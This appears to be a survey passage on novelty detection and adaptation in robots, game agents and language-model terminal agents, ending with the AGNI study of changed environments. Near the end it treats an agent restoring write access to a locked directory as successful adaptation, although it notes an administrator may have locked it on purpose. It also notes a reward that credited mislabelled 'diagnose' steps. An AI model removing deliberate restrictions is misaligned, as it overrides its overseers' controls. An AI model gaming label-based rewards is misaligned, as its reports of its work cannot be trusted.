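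They tested it with a real detector on a simulated aircraft taxiing along a runway. A network trained on 40,000 images from clear mornings estimated the aircraft's position, and the test added rain, snow and darkness. The fallback was to brake to a halt. The novelty score was the rebuilding error of an autoencoder, and 100 recorded runs served to set its threshold. If $N$ of those runs contain a serious position error, the chance of missing such an error is at most

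$$\delta + \frac{1}{N+1}$$

where $\delta$ is a tolerance that the designer chooses. With $N = 49$ and $\delta = 0.08$, for example, the limit is 10%. The guarantee holds only if the weather in use follows the same pattern as in the recorded runs.

In 900 test runs, the measured miss rate stayed within the limit at every tolerance. With the limit at 10%, no aircraft left the runway, and more than 80% of the aircraft that stopped would otherwise have failed. The guarantee holds even with a poor novelty score, which would only cause more unnecessary stops.

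Braking works in rain, snow and darkness, so this aircraft doesn't need to know why its camera has become unreliable. It still needs information that no novelty score contains: a model of how the aircraft moves, a reliable speed measurement, limits on outside disturbances, and recorded runs with true positions. The design also has no way to return to normal operation after an alarm.

### Choosing between fallbacks

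Many alarms don't call for a fallback. AESOP, the system that Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues built, uses a fast detector to raise the alarm and a slower language model to choose the response. The detector turns a description of the scene into a list of numbers and compares it with the lists for stored descriptions of ordinary scenes. The novelty score is higher when the closest match is less similar. After an alarm, the language model receives the scene description, the task and a list of possible interventions, and either picks an intervention or tells the robot to continue.

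The table shows how well several models judged unusual scenes described in text, such as a fighter jet near an air taxi (hazardous) or a plane on a known flight path (harmless).

| Model | Hazardous scenes where it chose a fallback | Harmless scenes where it chose a fallback | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (7B) | 52% | 46% | 52% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, reasoning first | 82% | 28% | 77% |
| GPT-4, answering directly | 65% | 6% | 79% |
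| GPT-4, reasoning first | 89% | 10% | 90% |

An agent that used a fallback after every alarm would score 100% in the first two columns. GPT-4 reasoned first and avoided nine in ten of the needless interruptions, but it failed to intervene in about one in nine hazards. The models are old, and newer ones would probably do better. The test graded only whether the agent intervened, not which intervention it chose.

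The robot has to stay safe while it waits for the answer. AESOP's controller plans a route to each fallback and keeps the routes identical for as long as the language model might take to answer, so the robot can still reach every fallback when the answer arrives. This usually makes the drone slow down. In 500 simulated scenarios, the drone always reached the landing area the language model had chosen. A fallback planner that ignored the delay did so in 23% of them, and one that started planning only after the alarm did so in 15%.

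The simulation allowed 1.5 seconds for an answer. When Sinha and colleagues timed the models for their experiments with a real drone, GPT-4 took 18.9 seconds on average to answer, and GPT-3.5 took 3.1. In 18.9 seconds, the simulated drone would fly about 47 metres at its average speed of 2.5 metres per second. GPT-4, the most accurate model, was therefore far too slow for the conditions in which recovery always succeeded.

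A system that chooses between fallbacks also needs a default for when it fails to choose one. *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) describes a vessel that uses a model for images and text to pick one of several numbered manoeuvres after an alert. If the model takes too long, gives an invalid answer or has no feasible manoeuvre to pick, the vessel holds its position and notifies its remote operators.

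Robot arms also need different responses to different unfamiliar situations. *FLARE* (2026) separates two situations that can both look unfamiliar to the arm's controller. If the arm is in an odd position but the objects are where they should be, the arm should try again. If an object has toppled over, trying again won't work, and the arm first has to restore the scene. *ForkCast* (2026) considers two other cases. If the target is hidden, a different camera view may help, and if an object has been displaced, the arm may need to change its movement.

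*InFeR* (Wang, Loo and Hsu, 2025) is the most direct test of how much knowing the cause of an alarm helps an agent respond. It used a four-legged robot that had learned to navigate from 30 hours of human-guided runs, and retrained the robot's network to compress each camera image into a code that normally stays close to a standard bell curve. The novelty score measures how far the code departs from that curve. *InFeR* then traces the score back to the image to produce a heatmap of the parts that raised it.

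If the heatmap is brightest on the left or right, the robot turns away from the cause on that side. Otherwise it backtracks by replaying its recent actions in reverse, which is safe only if nothing has moved in behind it. After a set number of failed attempts, it stops and asks for help.

Wang and colleagues compared this with a "blind" version that had the same detector but chose corrective actions at random. They ran each version 20 times in each situation. For a blacked-out camera or a dead end, the correct outcome was to ask for help.

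| Situation | Detected by both versions | Handled correctly with heatmap | Handled correctly at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera blacked out | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Dead end | 100% | 95% | 75% |
| Blocked, with a way out nearby | 100% | 75% | 55% |
| Moving obstacle close by | 90% | 85% | 55% |

Both versions detected the same share of failures in every situation, so the differences in success come from how the robots responded. When the camera was blacked out, moving could not fix the problem and both robots ended up asking for help, so the heatmap made no difference. In the other three situations combined, the robot with the heatmap succeeded in 51 of 60 trials and the robot without it in 37. But some of the failures near a way out happened because the heatmap highlighted the wrong area and steered the robot back into the obstruction.

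InFeR's heatmap shows where the cause of an alarm is but not what it is, so the robot turns left whether a pedestrian or a rubbish bin is on its right. This is enough for a robot that can only turn, back up or ask for help, because an agent needs to distinguish between novelties only when they call for different actions among those it can take. A robot that could also ask a pedestrian to move would need to tell a pedestrian from a bin.

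In these systems, people wrote the lists of responses in advance and included only ways to avoid or recover from trouble. An agent limited to such a list could get past the fence, but it would not take advantage of the better tree.

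## How can a system learn the new class or revise its plans after an alarm?

A system can adapt to a novelty by learning to recognise it or by correcting its model of how the world works. The recycling plant could add batteries to its classifier as a fourth class. A Monopoly player who finds that a fine has changed needs to correct their model of the rules and plan again, but has no new class to learn.

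To add a class, a system has to collect examples, group the ones that belong together, label each group, and train the classifier without losing accuracy on the existing classes. The greeting robot in *AI Autonomy* asks an unfamiliar guest's name, uses it as the label, and takes more photographs of the guest as training examples. The plant's flagged items, such as batteries, can't supply their own labels, so either a person has to label them or software has to group them by appearance.

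### Grouping inputs that have no labels

Category discovery is the task of sorting unlabelled inputs into classes using labelled examples from other classes. In the generalised version, some of the unlabelled inputs belong to known classes, as would happen if the inputs came from a detector that raises false alarms.

Feeney and colleagues tried the generalised version on NovelCraft, their Minecraft dataset. The labelled images came from the five known versions of the game, and the unlabelled images came from those five and five new ones. They took a vision transformer that had learned from ImageNet without labels and fine-tuned it to give similar activations to two altered copies of the same image, and to two labelled images of the same class. They then grouped the images using k-means, which repeatedly assigns each image to the nearest group centre and moves each centre to the average of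 its group. Labelled images had to stay in the group for their class.

Clustering accuracy is the share of images in the right group, after matching each group to a class so that as many images as possible count as correct overall. Fine-tuning improved accuracy much more for the labelled classes, from 32.4% to 83.9%, than for the new ones, from 25.7% to 41.9% (about 139 of the 332 new images).

Many of the new images ended up in the group for the standard game, probably because every image shows much the same landscape and the new object may fill only a small part of it. Some images from a small labelled class also ended up in a larger new class. K-means assumes groups of equal size, but a method without that assumption did no better on the new classes (39.1%).

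Feeney and colleagues also gave the software the number of new classes to look for, which plant staff wouldn't know. *Continual Generalized Category Discovery* (2025) measured the effect of estimating this number with the silhouette score, which is high when items lie much closer to their own group than to the nearest other group. Errors in the estimate lowered average accuracy by about 5.7 percentage points. On CIFAR-100, with new classes arriving in five batches, accuracy after the last batch was 74.9% for the old classes and 56.8% for the newest.

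Sometimes there is no single right number of new classes. Button cells and cylindrical batteries could be one class or two, depending on whether the plant needs separate bins, and grouping by appearance can't settle that. Jafarzadeh and colleagues treat ambiguity as a general issue in learning from an unlabelled stream. Standard category discovery also assumes a fixed set of new classes and plenty of labelled examples of the known ones, as *Generalized Category Discovery via Reciprocal Learning and Class-Wise Distribution Regularization* (2025) acknowledges.

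### Adding a class without losing the old ones

If a network trains only on batteries, it changes weights that it needs to recognise metal, glass and paper, and may stop recognising those materials. This is called catastrophic forgetting. The plant can avoid it by retraining the network on all the old and new examples together, but that takes more computation and requires keeping the old data.

Gummadi, Kent and colleagues (2022), in *SHELS*, instead protect the parts of the network that the old classes use. Their method begins before any novelty appears, by training the network to leave some of its units free. A penalty on the weights in the lower layers switches off redundant units. In the last layer, the network scores each class by the cosine of the angle between the activations $h$ and the class's weights $w_c$:

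$$\cos\theta_c = \frac{w_c \cdot h}{\|w_c\|\,\|h\|}$$

The cosine does not depend on the overall strength of the activations, so the network has to distinguish classes by which features are active. This tends to give each class its own combination of features.

For detection, SHELS uses $w_c \cdot h$ without dividing by the vectors' lengths, because dividing could make very faint activations count as a strong match. Each class has its own threshold, set one standard deviation below the average score of its correctly classified training examples. If cans in the metal class score 10 on average with a standard deviation of 2, the threshold for metal is 8, and an item that matches metal best but scores 7 counts as novel. This rule is strict enough that, if the scores follow a bell curve, about 16% of ordinary cans will also fall below the threshold. In most of Gummadi and colleagues' tests, SHELS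 was less accurate on known classes than the detector they compared it with.

When SHELS is confident enough that a batch of inputs is novel, it switches from detection to learning. It measures the importance $\rho(n)$ of each unit $n$ by its average activation on the data for the known classes. It then trains on the new class with an extra penalty:

$$\beta \sum_n \rho(n)\,\big\|W_n^{\text{new}} - W_n^{\text{old}}\big\|$$

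where $W_n$ contains the weights coming into the unit and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Changing the weights by a distance of 0.1 costs $0.2\beta$ for a unit with an average activation of 2, but nothing for a free unit. The new class therefore mostly uses free units. SHELS also fixes the connections from free units to important ones at zero, so that whatever the free units learn can't disturb the old classes. After training, it returns to detection with the larger set of classes.

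In tests on handwritten digits, the network needed both penalties. Without the one that frees units, accuracy on the new digits stayed at zero because the network had no free units to learn them. When the penalty on changing important weights was removed, the network learned the new digits but forgot the old ones. Another method, which kept 1% of the training data and learned from that sample, did better than SHELS, so a plant that can store some old pictures may not need SHELS.

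Gummadi and colleagues also ran detection and learning continuously, as one process, starting with seven digits in one test and four types of clothing in another. They introduced three new classes in each test, one at a time, and SHELS detected and learned all six. A system based on the Mahalanobis distance missed two of the new types of clothing.

But these tests made it unusually easy to go from detecting a new class to learning it. Each new batch contained a single new class, and after an alarm the agent was given more examples of that class. It never had to remove false alarms from its training data or find further examples itself.

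### How detection errors affect the new class

At a real plant, the flagged items would include both novel and ordinary ones. The detector described earlier caught 95 of the 100 novel items among 10,000 but also flagged 495 ordinary ones. If the plant used all 590 as examples of batteries, 84% of its examples would be wrong. A person could remove the false alarms, but would have to inspect all 590 items to get at most 95 useful pictures.

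Missed batteries can bias the new class because the detector doesn't miss them at random. Suppose the 100 novel items are 60 dull batteries and 40 shiny ones, and the detector catches 57 of the dull ones but only eight of the shiny ones. Shiny batteries then make up 12% of the battery examples instead of 40%, so the retrained classifier may keep labelling them as metal. Saving accepted items as new examples of metal would make this bias worse, because the 32 missed shiny batteries would enter the training data labelled as metal.

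*A Unified Evaluation Framework for Novelty Detection and Accommodation in NLP* (Varshney, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) measured how detection affects later learning. The researchers trained the language model BERT to identify who wrote an Amazon review, using 500 reviews from each of 100 authors. They then gave it 20,000 more reviews, half of them by 100 new authors. The system reported the reviews with the lowest maximum softmax probability (MSP) as novel. When a report was correct, the researchers revealed the author's name. The system then learned from these examples and was tested on identifying all 200 authors in a fresh set of reviews.

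The table compares the F1 scores of three ways of learning from the named reviews, after 1,000 and 10,000 reports. F1 combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ as $2PR/(P+R)$.

| Training | Known authors, 1,000 reports | Known authors, 10,000 reports | New authors, 1,000 reports | New authors, 10,000 reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain on all old and new examples | 67.3% | 81.2% | 10.1% | 73.8% |
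| Continue training on new examples only | 30.6% | 3.7% | 4.3% | 62.4% |
| Continue training on new examples and a sample of old ones | 70.3% | 84.5% | 16.4% | 76.8% |

Training on the new examples alone caused severe forgetting, and more reports made it worse. Including old examples prevented the forgetting, and F1 for the known authors rose. With full retraining, recall for the known authors barely changed (89.7% to 88.9%), but precision rose from 53.9% to 74.7%. Once the model had learned the new authors, it attributed fewer of their reviews to the known authors. A small sample of old reviews worked slightly better than using them all, and needed less training.

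The number of reports includes false alarms. At 10,000 reports, the detector had found between 76 and 85 of each author's 100 reviews for most of the new authors. That suggests about 8,000 correct reports and 2,000 false alarms. The false alarms didn't contaminate the training data because the researchers returned only the correct reports. In practice, somebody would have to check which reports were correct.

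Misses affected learning, since a missed review never became a training example. Authors with more detected reviews generally had higher F1 scores afterwards. With a weaker detector, 10,000 reports and full retraining gave an F1 of 39.2% for the new authors, compared with 73.8% with MSP as the detector.

### Detecting the next novelty

Once the plant has added a battery class, the system should stop flagging batteries as novel but still flag the next unfamiliar object. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Continual Learning* (2026) tests this by teaching a classifier several groups of classes in turn, each time treating the next group as novel. Ten groups give nine detection tests, because every group except the first serves as the novel group once before the classifier learns it.

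Learning can also interfere with the detector. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Continual Learning* (2025) points out that methods that prevent forgetting can change the activations a detector relies on. The classifier may still recognise cans but give them different novelty scores, so the plant should set its threshold again after every update.

Researchers have usually studied detection, category discovery and incremental learning separately. *OpenHAIV* (2025) combines them in one framework. *Learning After Model Deployment* (2025) describes a system that learns from each detected input as it arrives, and uses new classes it has only partly learned to find more novel inputs. This could speed up learning when the first alarms are correct, but early false alarms could lead to the self-poisoning that Balachandran found in adaptive detectors.

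### From a broken expectation to a new plan

Some agents have an explicit model of the rules, so they can predict the result of an action and compare it with what happens. A mismatch is a more informative alarm than a softmax score because it shows which predicted quantity was wrong and by how much.

*Methods and Mechanisms for Interactive Novelty Handling in Adversarial Environments* (Thai, Shen and colleagues, 2023) describes a Monopoly agent that works this way. It has a knowledge base of facts and rules, a novelty-handling component, and a planner. In the paper's example, a player with 500 in cash pays a fine of 50 to leave jail. The agent predicts the player will have 450 left, but observes 477.

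To explain the difference, the agent removes the fact that the fine is 50 and lets it take any whole value from 1 to 500. A solver then rules out every value that doesn't fit the observation. The remaining fine $f$ must satisfy

$$500 - f = 477$$

so the fine is now 23. The agent replaces the old value in its knowledge base and in the simulator that it uses for planning. For each possible move, the planner simulates several short continuations under the new rules, estimates the value of the position at the end of each, and averages the results. It then chooses the move with the highest average. Leaving jail is now cheaper, so the agent may choose to do so sooner.

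The agent also looks for changes to the set of possible actions. It flags unknown actions, actions that fail even though all their conditions are met, and actions that succeed even though some conditions are not. Separate modules search for different types of change.

One observation may not be enough to identify the change. Either a new fine of 23 or the old fine of 50 followed by a new rebate of 27 would explain the 477. The agent would need another observation to choose between these explanations, even if both were on its list. If the real change was a rebate and rebates were not on the list, it would settle on the wrong rule and make worse plans the next time. This kind of reasoning can work well when the designers have anticipated the type of change, even if they haven't anticipated its size, but it can't find a change the agent cannot describe. The solver can also take a long time to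 run, so Thai and colleagues used Python code instead when outside evaluators tested their agent.

An agent takes longer to learn that the probabilities of chance events have changed than to learn a new fine. An earlier agent, from *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties*, keeps a running estimate of how likely each number on a die is. Suppose its initial belief counts as much as ten rolls of each number. If the next 60 rolls include 30 sixes, its estimate for a six rises to (10 + 30)/(60 + 60), or one third, even though half the recent rolls were sixes.

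### Why detecting more did not always mean winning more

The earlier agent's results come from the independent SAIL-ON evaluation, where each run had 100 games and one lasting novelty. The agent played against three standard opponents, and the evaluators didn't tell its developers what the novelties were.

Detection accuracy was the share of runs in which the agent correctly reported the novelty and raised no false alarm before the novelty appeared. Win rate was the share of games won. Class novelties in the table include new types of property or action, attribute novelties include different rents or mortgage rates, and representation novelties include moving properties around the board.

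| Novelty | Detected by agent | Best competing detection | Won by agent | Best competing win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 76.5% | 63.6% |
| Class, easy | 40.0% | 20.0% | 71.1% | 58.4% |
| Class, medium | 46.7% | 20.0% | 64.9% | 61.9% |
| Class, hard | 48.0% | 24.0% | 28.9% | 43.2% |
| Attribute, easy | 90.3% | 80.0% | 70.5% | 62.3% |
| Attribute, medium | 90.0% | 90.0% | 94.4% | 68.5% |
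| Attribute, hard | 75.0% | 20.0% | 61.5% | 46.2% |
| Representation, easy | 52.0% | 3.3% | 75.0% | 58.4% |
| Representation, medium | 32.0% | 13.3% | 78.1% | 50.9% |
| Representation, hard | 32.0% | 20.0% | 81.6% | 67.7% |

As the class novelties got harder, the agent detected more of them but won fewer games. Across all nine categories, the correlation between its detection accuracy and its win rate was only about 0.17.

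On hard class novelties, the agent detected novelty more accurately than the best competitor but won fewer games, and the paper doesn't explain why. The agent detected the novelty in 48% of runs. If it had returned to its usual win rate of 76.5% in those runs, it would have won about 37% of its games overall, even if it had lost every game in the other runs. It won only 29%, so detection can't have restored its normal performance throughout the runs where it detected the novelty.

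The alarms may have come late, or the new rules may have limited how often any agent could win. The agent's planner may also have been a limitation. It uses a formula with adjustable values for things like rent and dice, so it can easily adjust to a new rent, but a new type of property or action may need a term that the formula doesn't have. The change may also have happened to affect the competitor's strategy less. The best competing win rate (43%) and detection rate (24%) may even come from different teams.

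The opposite pattern, high win rates with poor detection, is easier to understand. The agent reads some facts directly from the game's description of the board, so it can plan around a moved property without reporting a novelty. A run with a false alarm also doesn't count as detected, however well the agent adapts later.

Thai and colleagues' agent was much better at detection in its own independent evaluation, which covered more than 60 novelties and at least 600 runs. It raised no false alarms and detected the novelty in every run, except in the hard category of changed relations between properties, where it detected the novelty in 80% of runs. Performance was scored as the agent's win rate divided by a baseline of 65%, so a score of 100% means winning 65% of games.

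The agent's detection was worst in the hard relation category, yet it won about 94% of its games there after the change. Its lowest win rate, about 74%, was for hard changes to interactions between players, all of which it detected. Some relation changes appear only if the agent owns a complete colour set, such as the expensive green one. An agent that never completes the set won't detect the change, but it may not need to detect it.

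The evaluation shows less clearly how much adaptation helped. Before the novelty, win rates ranged from about 79% to 98% across categories, even though the agent was playing the standard game each time. After the novelty, win rates changed by less than this spread, at most about 7 points in either direction.

Thai and colleagues' internal test is more direct, because it compares the same planner with and without the component that handles novelties.

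| Novelty | Win rate with novelty handling | Win rate without it |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | 83.2% | 76.4% |
| Relations | 81.9% | 68.5% |
| Interactions | 89.6% | 72.5% |

Handling the novelty raised the win rate by 7 to 17 percentage points. The planner won most of its games even without this handling, partly because some novelties, such as a change in the price for selling houses, hardly affect the game. The test switched detection, characterisation and accommodation on or off together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

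### Learning a new plan by trial and error

An agent that can't work out what has changed can still try different actions until something works. Goel, Wei and colleagues (2024) tested this in *NovelGym*, using a grid-world version of the pogo-stick task, which has a standard plan of 13 steps. Their hybrid agent follows the plan until an action fails, then uses reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behaviour, to find a way back to a point where the plan works. They compared it with a neural network that had learned the whole task by reinforcement and kept training after the change.

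The table gives the average number of steps each agent needed to adapt.

| Change | Hybrid agent | Network trained on the whole task |
|---|---|---|
| Trees now require an axe | 68,160 | 114,240 |
| Agent must stand one square away from the trader | 96,480 | 350,880 |
| Fences surround the trees | 66,400 | 701,760 |
| Crafting table is on fire and needs water | 252,000 | 127,200 |

Both agents eventually succeeded in 92% to 100% of attempts. Keeping the parts of the plan that still worked saved a lot of time in three cases. Goel and colleagues write that the hybrid agents adapted faster to every novelty, but in their own figures the hybrid agents adapted more slowly to the fire. Even the fastest adaptation took 66,400 steps, about as many as carrying out the original plan 5,000 times. That is practical in simulation, but usually not for a robot that might break something on each attempt.

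Goel and colleagues also added a chest containing everything needed for the pogo stick. The hybrid agent never tried the chest because its old plan still worked and no action failed. Agents that kept training finished about three steps sooner on average, but going straight to the chest could have cut the 13-step plan to about four.

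## Do language-model agents adapt once they are told what has changed?

A language-model agent writes a command, reads the result and decides what to do next. Because it can read, researchers can tell it in plain words what has changed and measure how much that helps.

*When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested language-model agents that type commands in a computer terminal to do jobs such as processing files or starting a server. A change broke the agents' usual approach. The agents got no warning in some runs and a note describing the change in others.

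### Breaking an assumption behind a successful run

In Singh and colleagues' example, an agent has to save a report in the directory /workspace. It normally saves the file without checking for write access, because such directories are usually writable. The change makes /workspace read-only, so the usual command fails, but the agent can still save the report, for instance by restoring write access and trying again.

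A random change to an environment might not affect the agent, or might make the task impossible. Singh and colleagues therefore built AGNI (Assumption-Guided Novelty Injection), which bases its changes on what a successful agent relied on. GPT-5.5 attempts an ordinary task eight times, and AGNI keeps the task if at least one attempt succeeds. GPT-5.5 then reads the attempts, lists their unstated assumptions, proposes changes that would break one of them, and builds the changed environment and a new solution.

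AGNI keeps a change only if the new solution works, the task's original solution fails, and GPT-5.5 succeeds in at least one of eight fresh attempts without being told about the change. It discards the change if a successful attempt shows no sign of adapting or if any attempt involves cheating.

Each task then exists in three versions, with success rates $P_{\text{base}}$ in the original environment, $P_{\text{novel}}$ after the change, and $P_{\text{disc}}$ after the change with a note disclosing it. The share of the loss that disclosure recovers is

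$$\rho = \frac{P_{\text{disc}} - P_{\text{novel}}}{P_{\text{base}} - P_{\text{novel}}}$$

For the report-saving task, the note would state that /workspace is read-only. It would not mention restoring write access, because Singh and colleagues told the model that wrote the notes to leave out any hint of a fix.

### What the change cost and what the note recovered

The table shows success rates on 140 tasks from the Endless Terminals collection, with five runs per model on each version. The last column gives the share of runs on changed tasks in which the agent repeated an approach that had already failed.

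| Model | Original tasks | Changed tasks | Repeated a failed approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 74.5% | 9.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5% | 61.9% | 15.2% |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7% | 74.7% | 18.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4% | 74.2% | 17.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6% | 29.4% | 27.8% |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9% | 35.5% | 40.7% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5% | 23.6% | 28.1% |
| Average | 84.1% | 53.4% | 22.4% |

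Performance on the original tasks did not reliably predict how well an agent adapted. GPT-5.4-mini did better than Kimi-2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash before the change but scored about 12 points lower than both after it.

Average success also fell after the change on two harder collections. TB-Lite saw a drop of 26 points, to 37.6%, and Terminal-Bench 2 one of 16.4 points, to 39.8%. The loss on Terminal-Bench 2 looks small partly because the weaker models had few successes to lose. Mistral-Large-3 lost only 14.3 points there, but that was about two thirds of its successes. None of these averages estimates how much a typical software change would lower success, because Singh and colleagues deliberately chose a mix of mild and severe changes.

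On Endless Terminals, telling the models what had changed recovered 71.7% of the drop in success rate on average, ranging from 59.2% to 82.1% across models. A model with average figures would rise from 53.4% to about 75%, still almost nine points below its original success rate.

Some of that remaining loss occurs because another approach is hard to find. In one task, the environment blocks nohup, a command that agents normally use to start a server in the background. An agent that knows this still has to think of another way to start the server. Some changed tasks also take more steps, which gives the agent more chances to make a mistake.

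### Noticing the change without acting on it

None of these agents used a softmax score. The closest equivalent to an alarm was an agent treating something as unexpected, which Singh and colleagues call recognising the change. An agent diagnosed the change if it identified the cause well enough to guide a response, and revised its strategy if it got past the obstacle with a different approach.

GPT-5.5 recognised the change in 80.6% of runs and Grok-4.20 in 80.0%. But GPT-5.5 diagnosed it in 78.5% of runs and revised its strategy in 77.5%, compared with 55.3% and 47.1% for Grok-4.20. The two models detected the change about equally often, so detection can't explain why GPT-5.5 adapted much more often.

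Two runs on another task show how this can happen. The agent had to count the lines containing ERROR, WARNING and INFO in log files whose text encoding had been changed. Ordinary searches returned counts of zero without any error message. A GPT-5.4-mini agent doubted the zeros, inspected the raw bytes, worked out the encoding and got the right counts. A GPT-5.5 agent also doubted them, but it kept running similar searches and finally reported that the words were absent.

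Grok-4.20's figures also give a rough idea of how much the note helps an agent that has already noticed something. Grok-4.20 failed to recognise the change in 20% of runs. If all of those runs failed without the note and succeeded at the model's usual rate of 71.9% with it, the overall success rate would rise by about 14 points. But the note recovered at least 59.2% of every model's loss, which for Grok-4.20 means at least 21.5 points, so at least seven points must have come from runs in which the agent had already recognised that something was wrong.

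Diagnosis seems to matter even when an agent changes its approach. When Grok-4.20 revised its strategy after a diagnosis, it completed the task 64% of the time, compared with 20% when it revised without one. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 96% and 68%. The tasks with an obvious cause may also have been easier, so diagnosis may not account for the whole difference.

These stage figures are less reliable than the success rates. Fixed scripts graded success, but a judge based on GPT-5.5 labelled the stages, including those in GPT-5.5's own runs. The judge was also given each run's pass or fail result. It was instructed not to infer a diagnosis from a pass, but the result could still have influenced its labels. It could take into account only visible reasoning, and Singh and colleagues ran Grok-4.20 in a non-reasoning mode but GPT-5.5 at high reasoning effort.

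More reasoning helped some models adapt. Going from low to high effort raised GPT-5.4-mini's success on changed tasks from 41.5% to 61.9%, a larger gain than on original tasks, where success rose from 85.4% to 94.5%. Kimi-2.6 did best on changed tasks at medium effort (74.7%) and dropped to 70.8% at high effort.

### Does a general warning help as much?

The note named the changed component and reached agents before they had made a plan. Singh and colleagues did not test an alarm that indicated only that something had changed. The 71.7% therefore measures the value of a full description compared with no information, and an alarm alone might have recovered part of it.

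*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested a warning that is closer to an alarm. Agents completed tasks using simulated tools, some of which returned an error or silently gave wrong data. One version of the prompt warned that tools may fail, and advised agents to check that results made sense and to stop if no available approach could work. The table gives success rates, averaged over all fault types, for the four models that did best overall.

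| Model | No faults | Faults, no warning | Faults, general warning | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.3% | 26.4% | 46.3% | 44% |
| GPT-5.5 | 70.0% | 31.2% | 43.6% | 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.0% | 21.9% | 42.0% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 69.8% | 31.1% | 40.8% | 25% |

All four shares are below the lowest share in the disclosure test, even though the warning came with advice on what to do. The tasks and faults were too different for a direct comparison, but the results fit the idea that telling an agent what has changed helps more than warning it that something may have changed.

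In some tasks, an agent needs to know little more than that it failed. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) reports that agents that turn questions into database queries do about as well with a raw error message as with more detailed feedback, and that what matters is detecting the failure and retrying. This is probably because rewriting the query is a sensible response to almost any error in that task.

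### Newer models and hidden rules

*AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on unannounced changes. In one scenario, the agent supervises a factory schedule and picks one of four actions for each order, from leaving the schedule alone to moving the order to another line. A hidden rule based on three of eight measurements determines the best action, and the agent can test invented cases to learn it. Partway through, a new measurement replaces one of the three, and another of the original three starts to count in the opposite direction.

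Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Sol 61.9% on a scale where random choices score 0% and perfect choices score 100%. Six of the eight models did clearly better than chance before the change. Those six lost an average of 26.9 points immediately after the change and were still 7 to 19 points below their earlier level at the end.

Wang and colleagues also asked the agents, before the change and again at the end, which measurements mattered. In 36.3% of episodes the agent gave the same answer both times, so it had apparently not updated its idea of the rule at all. This share was 12.1% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, 21.9% for GPT-6 Sol and 65.6% for the smaller GPT-6 Luna.

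Agents did not always use the evidence they collected. In one factory episode, GPT-6 Sol tested two cases that differed only in whether the line's output was rising or falling, and the results showed that this measurement now worked in reverse. GPT-6 Sol correctly identified the replacement measurement but still interpreted the output trend in the old direction. When Wang and colleagues forced agents to run more tests, average scores did not improve. Scores rose by about 10 points when agents could look back at the cases they had already handled, though one model got worse because it relied on cases from before the change.

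### Missing an unexpected advantage

A change can also make a task easier, but agents don't always take advantage of it. One agent in a Minecraft-style environment never opened a chest of ready-made parts. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) planted a complete solution in language-model agents' environments. On Terminal-Bench, the agents found the solution in 79% to 81% of runs but opened or ran it in only 37% to 50%. In AppWorld, a set of everyday tasks such as managing email, GPT-OSS-120B saw documentation for a command that "returns the complete solution to this task" in 97.5% of runs but called it in only 0.5%.

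Engländer and colleagues conclude that the agents lack curiosity about their environment. Some agents may instead have avoided the planted solution because using it looked like cheating, but two results suggest that at least some were following a routine rather than making a deliberate choice. More reasoning raised GPT-OSS-120B's use of the planted solution on Terminal-Bench from 11% to 37%, and removing a dedicated file-editing tool made agents in software tasks more likely to use solutions they had found.

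### Training agents to adapt

Singh and colleagues also tried to train Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to adapt, using reinforcement learning with a reward for each completed task. Every training set had 8,000 tasks. In two of the sets, half the tasks were ordinary and half were AGNI's changed versions, either of the same tasks or of different ones. The table shows success on the Endless Terminals test tasks, which were not in any training set.

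| Training | Original tasks | Changed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3% | 7.1% |
| Ordinary tasks only | 56.9% | 11.1% |
| Half changed, from different tasks | 56.2% | 27.6% |
| Half changed, from the same tasks | 59.8% | 29.5% |
| Same tasks, with labelled steps | 64.3% | 37.9% |
| Labelled steps, reward for recovering and checking | 69.6% | 38.0% |
| Labelled steps, reward for trying new fixes | 53.9% | 25.1% |
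| Labelled steps, reward for new fixes, checking and finishing | 67.0% | 38.8% |

Training on ordinary tasks taught the model to do those tasks but raised its score on changed ones by only four points. Training in changed environments added about 17 more points, with no loss on the original tasks. Another method, ECHO, also trains the model to predict the terminal's output. With ECHO and only ordinary tasks, the model scored 26.3% on changed tasks, almost as high as with training in changed environments, so learning how the environment normally behaves may be another way to help a model adapt.

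The model had to label each command as executing, inspecting, diagnosing, revising or verifying, and to reason about that purpose before writing the command. Requiring the labels only at test time raised success on changed tasks from 29.5% to 32.6%, while training with them raised it to 37.9%.

Extra rewards for particular kinds of step changed the model's behaviour much more than its success. When rewarded for trying new fixes, the model labelled a step as diagnosing or revising soon after a failure in 88.2% of cases, up from 31.5%. But the share of commands that failed rose from 17.0% to 41.2%, and fewer tasks succeeded. The reward depended on labels and on whether commands ran, so a step labelled "diagnose" could earn credit even if the diagnosis was wrong.

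The training gains may be partly specific to AGNI, because the same pipeline produced the changes for both training and testing. On the harder TB-Lite tasks, training on changed versions of the same tasks raised the success rate after a change only slightly, from 2.7% to 5.0%. A larger model, Qwen3-14B, improved from 24.6% to 35.5% on Endless Terminals and from 2.9% to 5.5% on TB-Lite.

### When the change is a restriction

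Each AGNI task is a terminal job with a single deliberate change, and Singh and colleagues caution that their results don't establish reliable adaptation to several changes at once, in very long tasks or in open-ended use. Their measure of success also doesn't consider whether the agent should have removed the obstacle. Restoring write access to /workspace counts as adapting, but on a real system an administrator may have locked the directory on purpose, in which case the agent should save the report elsewhere or ask. If the lock is a fault, the agent can reasonably remove it. A note that the directory is read-only would be accurate in both cases, so the agent couldn't tell from it which response is right.
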